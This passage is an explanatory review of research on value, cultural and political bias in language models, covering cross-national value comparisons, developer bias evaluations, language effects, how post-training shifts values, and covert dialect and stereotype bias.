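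Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, gave psychological questionnaires to two versions each of ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot. Each company's models largely reflected the norms and values of their home culture. They also found that people whose culture matched the model's came up with more useful solutions to local problems, though not more original ones. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, a short workshop paper by Kan, He and colleagues (2026), reports that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models favour harmony.

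Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks. In the 20-country evaluation, the models had to portray people of a stated nationality, so it mainly tested how well they could imitate each country. Negru and colleagues named no nationality, so their results are closer to the models' default leanings. A Chinese model may lean towards Chinese values by default and still portray Americans more accurately than it portrays Chinese people, because its training text contains more about Americans.

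Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English also fails to separate the effect of the developer from that of the language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, in which models rated political figures, found that the divide between models from different regions largely followed the divide between languages. A developer's location can influence the training text, the choice of languages and the rules about what a model may say, and outsiders can't easily separate these influences in a closed model. Some of the differences may reflect law rather than culture. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. If a model avoids a topic because of these regulations, the avoidance is poor evidence about the values of Chinese people.

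### A profile unlike any country's

A model's values can be closer to one country's than to any other's without being close to them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios to each of 106 models and compared the results with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. They scored people and models on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include stimulation, self-direction, tradition and security.

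The largest distance between any two national populations was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even the most similar country. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in average values and the rest from differences in spread. The table gives some models' distances from the average of all human respondents. The typical distance between people was 0.527.

| Model | Developer's country | Distance from the human average |
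|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | China | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 0.920 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 1.505 |

The developer's location explains little of this. DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2 were about as far from the human average as GPT-5, and all three were closest to the same type of person, one who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. About 10.5% of the survey's respondents belong to this type, yet it was the nearest match for nine of the twelve closed models that Zhang and colleagues list.

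People differ from one another by nearly as much as Claude Opus 4.6 differs from the average, so it would not stand out much as an individual. But a model that talks to millions of people is more like a population, and a population this far from the average would be unusual. The models' answers also varied little, and 11 of 21 representative models had less spread than any country in the survey. This is partly because a country's spread comes from thousands of different people, while a model's comes from one system under different prompts. The details of the profiles deserve less weight than the distances, because the text and the table in *Do LLMs Have Values?* give different leading values for the largest group of people.

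These results don't necessarily contradict the distance of 0.20 units that Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Finland. Tao and colleagues placed the models on a map with only two axes, while Zhang and colleagues compared them on ten values. Two profiles can share a point on the map and still differ on values that the map leaves out. GPT-4o may well be closer to Finland than to Jordan without closely matching the values that Finns express.

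The high scores for self-direction and stimulation fit the individualist lean that Jeripity Venkata found in written advice, though the two studies used different questions and scoring.

### Political values

Tests of political values often measure whether a model is fair to opposing sides, rather than whether its views match a population's. Outside researchers have mostly found that models lean left. Much of their evidence comes from forced-choice questionnaires, but Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors relied on users' perceptions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral answers. Perceived slant depends partly on the reader, so this result is better evidence of the lean's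 direction than of its size.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), a US executive order in July 2025 aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government use but left it unclear how companies could comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of political bias that autumn.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, for example, one question complains of "racist border militarization" and another says that the country "is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 then graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. It marked them down for five faults:

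- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- amplifying the user's slant
- dismissing the user's point of view
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reports worst-case political bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, with scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any sign of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that figure gives little idea of how often the political ones are biased.

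The overall score doesn't distinguish liberal bias from conservative bias, so a model that took each side half the time would do badly on it. OpenAI does report that charged liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. This fits the left lean that outsiders report, although the liberal questions may also have been more provocative.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test of six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama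 4 66%.

The grader was a Claude model, so it may have favored other Claude models. When GPT-5 graded the answers instead, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% agreement that Anthropic had found between people in a similar exercise. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't carry out the request. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether evasion counts as unfairness. The test conditions also differed, because the Claude models, Grok 4 and Llama 4 ran with their developers' standing instructions (system prompts), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores.

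Later Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So many models score between 94% and 97% that the test no longer distinguishes well between them.

These scores don't refute the outside findings, because a model can help both sides equally and still favour one. It could argue equally well for taking the job abroad and for staying with elderly parents, and get a perfect score for even-handedness, yet usually recommend the job when users ask what they should do. Anthropic also trains its models for the quality the evaluation measures, by rewarding answers that fit traits such as avoiding strong partisan stances. High scores are therefore good evidence that the models treat opposing American political requests alike, but much weaker evidence about values that nobody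 singled out in training.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

Both companies concentrated on American politics, and OpenAI's detailed test was in English. Waight, Yang and colleagues examined how models describe governments in different languages in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature in 2026. In one of their six studies, they asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared the pairs of answers without knowing the original language of each, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. If the language had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune, so the effect is not confined to models made in China.

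The percentage measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. The same pattern appeared with questions that real users had asked, so it did not depend on specially chosen questions. The pattern also extended to questions about Russia and North Korea.

Waight and colleagues attribute the difference to state media in the training text. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training language models, and found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models given the first half of a distinctive state media phrase completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text.

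To test the effect of such material directly, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model, but it can't show how much of the difference in a commercial model comes from this source, because developers don't publish their full training data and training on human feedback may also differ between languages.

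The last study covered 37 countries in which one language dominates. Models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference where it was freest. This is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge in Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the claim alone. They have since repeated the Chinese comparison on newer models, all of which still gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

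Durmus and colleagues had found that asking in Chinese or Russian did not make a model's answers resemble those of the languages' speakers. The two results are compatible, because Durmus and colleagues compared a model with whole populations on questions about religion, family, work and politics, while Waight and colleagues compared a model's answers about governments in one language with its answers in another. A model could give more favorable answers about the Chinese government when asked in Chinese, while its answers about marriage and parents stayed closest to those of Americans. The shift also need not bring its answers closer to Chinese people's views, since state media coverage of the leadership may differ from what the public thinks.

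## Does post-training reduce the bias, leave it or add to it?

A model's value bias could come from the text it first learned from, the example answers it imitated or the comparisons people made between its answers. Researchers can start to separate these sources by testing models before and after post-training. Their results conflict. Post-training appears to have moved some models' values closer to those of particular groups of people and left other models' values roughly unchanged.

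### OpenAI's early models

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. Four were base models, and the companies had trained the other five further on example answers or human feedback. The base models best matched people with moderate politics and low incomes, while OpenAI's later tuned models best matched liberals, high earners and the well educated. The table gives the representativeness scores of one base model and one tuned model for some of these groups.

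| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Every score was lower for text-davinci-003 than for davinci, including the score for liberals, the ideological group that text-davinci-003 matched best. The ranking changed because the scores for conservatives, moderates and poorer people fell further.

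Much of the general fall probably comes from the tuned model's tendency to put more than 99% of its probability on one option. To find out whose answer that was, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's opinions to concentrate them on the group's most popular answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to these sharpened versions of liberal and moderate opinion. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which the researchers describe as almost a caricature.

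On ideology and income, the political shift appeared only in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The earlier text-davinci-001 still matched moderates (0.716) very slightly better than liberals (0.715), and the poorest group better than the richest. AI21's tuned model kept the base models' profile, matching moderates (0.804) better than liberals (0.788). Even OpenAI's two later models were closest to conservatives on religion. Something in how OpenAI made those two models may have caused the shift, but tuning alone does not seem to be enough.

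Every model, tuned or not, was a poor match for certain groups, including people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Almost none of the contractors who trained InstructGPT were over 65, but this can't fully explain the poor match with older people, because the base models, whose answers no contractor had ranked, matched them poorly too.

These results compare commercial products, not successive versions of one model. Santurkar and colleagues had to sort the models into base and tuned using the companies' incomplete public descriptions, and they warn that one supposed base model may have had some instruction training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that part of the shift comes from a tendency to choose certain answer letters.

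In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) provided other early evidence of a shift, using contentious questions written by a language model. According to Santurkar and colleagues, Perez's team found that models trained with human feedback often took left-leaning and pro-environmental positions. But Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF made little difference to whose opinions their model resembled.

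### Following one model through training

Bhatia and colleagues avoided unknown training histories by doing the post-training themselves. They started with base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy the same questions.

The questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people from 75 countries. Many asked only for facts, such as the current rate of immigration. Bhatia and colleagues kept questions that called for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and selected 50 on each of 11 topics. Each copy of a model wrote five answers to each of the 550 questions. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of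 them.

They called a change in these averages a value drift. Its magnitude for a stance $s$ on a topic $T$ is a simple difference:

$$M_s(T)=V_s(T)_{\text{end}}-V_s(T)_{\text{start}}$$

Here $V_s(T)$ is the average probability of that stance, measured at the start and end of a training stage. A second measure, drift time, is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means the probability came close to that point after a tenth of the training steps.

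The researchers fine-tuned each base model on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic examples of ordinary tasks. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

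Each model moved towards the stances in its examples. Among the WildChat examples related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples supported the topic. Both datasets' creators wanted models to follow instructions and had not set out to teach a view on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the main influence on a model's final values. This tells us when their models acquired the values, but not where the values came from. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, and OpenAI had already trained it on human feedback. A model fine-tuned to imitate those answers may therefore pick up values that GPT-3.5 learned from people's preferences.

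### Why ordinary preference data changes little

After supervised fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two widely used preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains human comparisons that Anthropic collected, and UltraFeedback contains AI feedback. They tried PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. It only requires the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one by a fixed margin.

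The researchers describe the resulting drifts as minimal, and stances on abortion stayed fairly stable. With UltraFeedback, however, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, both larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that Alpaca had produced. In all nine combinations of three algorithms and three topics (abortion, immigration and climate change), support rose and neutral answers became less common. Preference training rarely overturned the values set earlier, but it tended to make the models take a side slightly more often.

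The researchers attribute the generally small changes to a small "value gap" in the datasets, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. The two answers in a pair mostly differ in length, tone or style. Suppose an annotator sees two replies to the user with elderly parents and a job offer abroad, and both encourage the user to go. Choosing the better organised reply teaches the model to organise its advice, but not to recommend staying more often. If the replies disagree but annotators choose each side equally often, the effects on the model's stance will roughly cancel out.

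To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide value gap. They took prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supportive and one opposing answer to each, which produced 9,453 pairs. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was.

The effect depended heavily on the algorithm. For the smaller Llama model on immigration, the results were as follows:

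- **PPO** barely changed the probability of support, by 0.00 when the data favoured support and −0.02 when it favoured opposition.
- **DPO** produced a drift of 0.53 towards support when the data favoured it. When the data favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way, and opposition did not become its main stance.
- **SimPO** raised support by 0.15 when the data favoured it, and took about a third of the training to do so.

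A wide value gap can therefore change a model's values, but it doesn't always do so. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger drifts. They think DPO has more effect when the preferred answer is already fairly likely, which would explain why it strengthened an existing lean more easily than it reversed one. SimPO changes the model little once the preferred answers lead by the required margin.

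The experiment is the most direct evidence about which stage of training matters, but the models were small by current standards, and commercial developers use much larger private datasets. Bhatia and colleagues point to a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which reports a similar pattern for safety in Google's Gemini. If that result holds, supervised fine-tuning is also important in at least one large commercial model, although safety is not the same as values on disputed questions.

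### Japan as the default example

Post-training can also affect which cultures a model brings up when nobody has named one. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) uses 1,320 questions about culture, translated into 24 languages. A typical question asked the model to choose a place and briefly say what values shape family life there. GPT-4o-mini then listed the countries mentioned in each answer, and was right about 98% of the time in a check of 264 answers.

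The researchers asked eight finished models these questions, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models usually chose a country where people speak the language of the question. Cohere's Command R did so in 43% of its answers and GPT-4o-mini in 78%. Among the remaining answers, Japan came first or tied for first in six of the eight models. Even in English, the eight models together mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

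The pattern varied by subject, with the United States overtaking Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan dropping to third or fourth place on politics and history. The tendency to choose Japan is surprising because earlier research had mostly found a lean towards the West. It may arise partly because Japan makes a vivid example of "culture". It doesn't mean that the models prefer Japanese values, since a model could describe Japanese ideas of family duty at length and still advise a user to take a job abroad.

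To find out when the tendency appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B, in English only. The base models spread their choices more evenly, while the tuned models concentrated on Japan and the United States. The researchers then looked at OLMo models, for which AI2 has also released the versions that come straight after supervised fine-tuning. They measured how evenly each version spread its mentions across countries, using normalised entropy. This measure is usually defined as

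$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_c\ln p_c$$

where $K$ is the number of countries and $p_c$ is the share of mentions that country $c$ receives. A score of 1 means that all the countries receive equal shares, and a score near 0 means that one country receives almost all of them.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
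| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In all four cases, most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. This agrees with Value Drifts, although that paper used different models, questions and measures. Later training did little to restore the balance, except in OLMo-2-32B, which regained about half of what it had lost.

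Fernandez de Landa and colleagues say that tuning lowered the entropy of every model, but in their figures Gemma-2-9B's entropy rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71. Most of the tuned models mentioned more countries in total than their base versions, adding many that they rarely chose. If $K$ is the number of countries that each model mentions, a longer list lowers the entropy score even when the rest of the distribution hardly changes.

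One way to correct for this is to calculate how many equally popular countries would give the same unnormalised entropy. After tuning, that number falls from about 39 to 30 for Llama 3.1 8B, so its answers did become more concentrated. For Gemma 2 27B it rises from about 29 to 40, which means its answers became less concentrated, even though its normalised score fell from 0.77 to 0.73. By this measure, nine of the twelve tuned models were more concentrated than their base versions and three were less concentrated. The general finding still holds, but it is weaker than it appears from the normalised scores.

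For the base models, the researchers also reworded each question as a sentence to complete. They acknowledge that the two kinds of model interact differently, which may explain some of the difference between them.

A similar narrowing occurs in a task unrelated to culture. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that when models had to choose random whole numbers from 0 to 10, common post-training methods made the choices less random and biased them towards numbers that people tend to prefer. Some of the concentration on a few countries may therefore come from a general loss of variety rather than from anything the training examples taught about Japan.

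### A pull towards the ideal

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) found another kind of bias in language models. When people say what is normal, their answers often fall between what is common and what they consider good, and the models' answers showed a similar pull. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring Value Biases*, called this a value bias. The term has a different meaning there, because the pull is towards whatever the model itself describes as ideal, whether or not any group of people shares it.

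The first experiment tested GPT-4 with an invented hobby called "glubbing". The prompt listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, which averaged 45, and gave each person a grade. GPT-4 then had to pick a sample number of hours. Its choices averaged 46.7 when more hours earned better grades and 36.5 when fewer hours did. GPT-4 could state the average correctly in both cases, so it had not simply misread the numbers.

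The researchers then turned to 500 real concepts, such as how many hours of television people watch in a day. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the average $A$, the ideal $I$ and simply the number of hours a person watches, which they treated as a sample $S$. They calculated the pull as

$$\alpha=(A-S)\times\operatorname{sign}(A-I)$$

If a model puts the average at three hours and the ideal at one, a sample of two and a half hours gives a pull of +0.5. A positive value means that the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. With no pull, this should happen about half the time. Sivaprasad and colleagues tested five Llama models both before and after tuning:

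| Model | Base: samples on the ideal side | Tuned: samples on the ideal side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The tuned version scored higher in all five pairs, but every base model except the smallest already showed a statistically significant pull. In Llama 3 70B, about four-fifths of the excess over 50% was there before tuning. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the pull seems to come from pretraining and that RLHF strengthens it. Their comparison can't isolate RLHF's effect, since the tuned models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. On the project page for *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers acknowledge that they have separated the possible causes only coarsely so far.

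The percentages count how often a sample falls on the ideal side, not how far it moves. Some of the increase may come from tuned models giving more consistent answers. If a base model's estimates of the average and the ideal are noisy, its samples will fall on either side more or less by chance, which brings the percentage closer to 50 even if the underlying pull is just as strong.

This pull could make a model's values look like facts. If a user asks how often adults visit their parents, a model that treats frequent visits as ideal may give too high a number, without offering an opinion on what people should do. The direction of the pull is hard to predict from human values. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared the size and direction of the pull in models and people across concepts and found almost no correlation (−0.02).

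### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers varied different parts of post-training. Santurkar and colleagues compared base models with finished products, so their results combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and anything else the companies changed. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF, which leaves the effects of earlier training in place. If supervised fine-tuning usually sets a model's values, as the results of Bhatia and colleagues suggest, base and finished models could differ greatly even if additional RLHF has little effect.

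The training data also differed. Bhatia and colleagues found small value gaps in two public datasets, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the comparisons used to train text-davinci-003. If OpenAI's annotators often chose between answers that took different sides, preference training could have contributed much more to the liberal shift than it did in the public experiments. OpenAI's choice of algorithm would have mattered too, because PPO changed the smaller Llama model little even when the value gap was wide.

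Some measures detect a change in direction and others a loss of variety. A base model might recommend the job abroad in 60% of its answers and staying in 40%, and after training the split might be 95 to 5. A test that records only the more common recommendation would show no change. Entropy would fall sharply, but it would fall just as much if the model had switched to recommending staying 95% of the time. The representativeness score responds to both kinds of change, which is why text-davinci-003 could move further from liberals and still end up closer to them than to conservatives.

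Base models are also hard to compare fairly with tuned ones. They may favour certain letters in multiple-choice questions, and they often need a reworded prompt to answer open questions. Part of any difference between the two may therefore come from learning to follow instructions. Comparisons that start after supervised fine-tuning largely avoid this problem, because the model can already answer questions at both points. The finding that ordinary preference data causes fairly small drifts is therefore more reliable than most estimates of how far a tuned model has moved from its base version.

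Changing a model's values does not necessarily change its bias. Bhatia and colleagues did not compare their models with any population, so their results show how far the models' values moved but not whether they moved closer to those of any group. The Llama model became more neutral on immigration, but whether it also became less biased depends on the reference point.

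## Why does avoiding offensive answers leave value bias in place?

Suppose that before any safety training, a model advises 60% of users to take a job abroad, advises 25% to stay with their parents, and insults the other 15%. Its developers then remove the insults and change nothing else. The remaining answers must add up to 100%, so the share recommending the job rises to 71% and the share recommending staying to 29%. The ratio between them is still 2.4 to 1.

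The same is true of any set of banned answers. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $p(B)$ is the total probability of the banned answers, the filtered model gives each remaining answer the probability

$$p'(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(B)}$$

The formula divides every surviving probability by the same number, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. A better insult detector would not help, because both polite answers would still pass.

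Filtering can even increase the lean. The insulting answer in this example says that only a selfish child would leave, so it also argues for staying. Before the filter, 60% of the answers favoured leaving and 40% favoured staying, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Afterwards the ratio is 2.4 to 1. The filter had no rule about careers or parents, but it moved the advice towards careers because all the rude answers favoured staying.

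The clean filter is a baseline that describes what happens when training carries no information about which acceptable answer to prefer. Real training can change the balance among acceptable answers. If the answers recommending the job also tend to be better organised, their share will grow. Training against "only a selfish child would leave" may make gentler appeals to duty less likely, because they use similar words and arguments. Supervised fine-tuning can also move a model's stance, and a loss of variety could make odds of 2.4 to 1 much more lopsided.

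*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts about racial stereotypes. Explicit prompts asked, for example, how far the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver", while implicit prompts asked it to match "black" or "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Tuning cut biased responses to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on implicit prompts, where 50% would show no lean. A filter that only removed openly racist statements would have left the implicit figure at about 64%.

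Sun and colleagues argue that the tuned model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the context is unclear, so its safeguards against racism aren't triggered. If so, some of the 91.4% may come from associations with the colour rather than with people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure for the tuned model was 38.5%, below an even split. The experiment is good evidence that training can change associations nobody meant to change, but weaker evidence that it made the model more prejudiced against Black people.

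### Raters penalise only what they recognise

An answer can be polite and well written but still wrong for the person who receives it. *ALIGN* (Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang, 2025) cites an example from Naous and colleagues (2024) in which a language model suggests drinking wine after Maghrib prayer. Maghrib is the Muslim prayer at sunset, and Islam forbids alcohol. A rater who knew neither fact would see only a friendly suggestion for the evening.

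Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model learns little from a mistake that few raters notice. Suppose raters compare the wine suggestion with an equally good answer that suggests tea. If 5% of them recognise the problem and always choose tea, while the rest choose at random, the wine answer still wins 47.5% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a difference of only 0.1 points. If half the raters recognised the problem, the difference would be 1.1 points. If only 5% recognised it and the other 95% slightly preferred the wine answer, choosing it 55% of the time, it would win 52% of all comparisons and get the higher reward.

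Raters from more countries and written guidelines would both help with mistakes of this kind, but whoever writes the guidelines has to know what to include. Liu and colleagues point out that much cultural knowledge works as common sense, which people within a culture rarely spell out. Raters may also accept a caricature of a country they don't know, such as the exaggerated account of Russian disapproval of sex between unmarried people.

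Even a perfectly informed rater would miss some biases, because no single answer contains them. A lean towards the job abroad shows only in the proportion of answers that favour it across thousands of conversations, and a rater who compares two answers at a time never sees that proportion. Raters would also miss models' tendency to choose Japan when a question lets them pick any country, since nothing is wrong with any one answer about Japan.

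### Bias in judgements that aren't openly about values

Models also make judgements, such as which applicant suits a job, without stating an opinion. A covert bias shows in these indirect judgements but contradicts the model's answers to direct questions. Most research on covert bias concerns stereotypes about groups rather than a lean towards some people's values. It is still relevant because it tests whether training that makes a model's explicit statements less offensive also changes its other judgements.

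In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and four older families of models for prejudice against speakers of African American English. They borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers put tweets in African American English or Standard American English into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". In one version, the Standard American English tweets were translations of the African American English ones, so only the dialect differed.

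The adjectives the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments since 1933. The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's words, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers. No real court would decide a case on so little evidence, but the difference shows that dialect alone could change the models' decisions.

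To see what human feedback had done, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They rated how favourable each model's five strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Test | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Openly describing African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the first change was statistically significant. The gap between open and covert judgements grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1 because the open descriptions improved while the covert ones stayed much the same. Hofmann and colleagues write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but the increase they measured between these two models could easily have been due to chance.

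They again explain this by what people recognize. People know what open racism looks like, so developers filter it out of the training text and raters reject it. Far fewer people notice prejudice against a dialect, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback, however. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided that problem by training the models themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons using DPO and two other preference-training methods, ORPO and RLOO, and trained Mistral 7B using DPO. They then repeated the dialect test, scoring each trait $t$ as

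$$q(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt containing a tweet in African American English, $y_i$ is the same prompt with the tweet in Standard American English, and $n$ is the number of pairs. A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly to African American English. To measure overt bias, the researchers replaced the tweets with labels such as "Black" and "White". The table shows how much the average trait score changed after DPO.

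| Model | Change in covert score | Change in overt score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +0.175 | −0.365 |
| Llama 3 8B, with supervised fine-tuning first | +0.053 | −0.032 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.044 | −0.116 |

The scores are logarithms, so a change of +0.175 makes a typical trait word about 19% more likely after African American English relative to Standard American English. With supervised fine-tuning first, the increase is about 5%. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes a model's biases harder to change later. This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that preference training rarely overturns the values set by supervised fine-tuning.

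An average does not show which traits changed. Llama 3 initially linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English and neutral ones to Standard American English, and this pattern remained after each of the three methods. Mistral began with a different pattern and also largely kept it. Training for three passes through the data instead of one did not remove the bias, and neither did using two other preference datasets. The covert bias therefore depended more on the base model than on the preference training.

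These results differ in part from those for GPT-3.5. When the prompts named a racial group, the models that Barnhart and colleagues tested still linked African Americans to unfavourable traits, so this training had not removed the overt bias either. The researchers also had the resources to train only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), and fuller training might have changed more. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had much more post-training, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it linked nearly all of them more strongly to Standard American English, so one bias seemed to have replaced another.

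### From word lists to decisions

Dialect is only one possible cue. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. (The lead author is not the Bai of *Constitutional AI*.) GPT-4 looked almost free of bias on standard tests. For example, when questions about people gave too little information for an answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

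The researchers' first test gives a model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two labels after each. They score the result as

$$B=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

The labels are $s_a$ and $s_b$, the words that stereotypes connect with them are $X_a$ and $X_b$, and $N$ is the number of pairings. In one run, GPT-4 matched "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" with five of seven sciences, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype. In another run, GPT-4 scored 1 by matching all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

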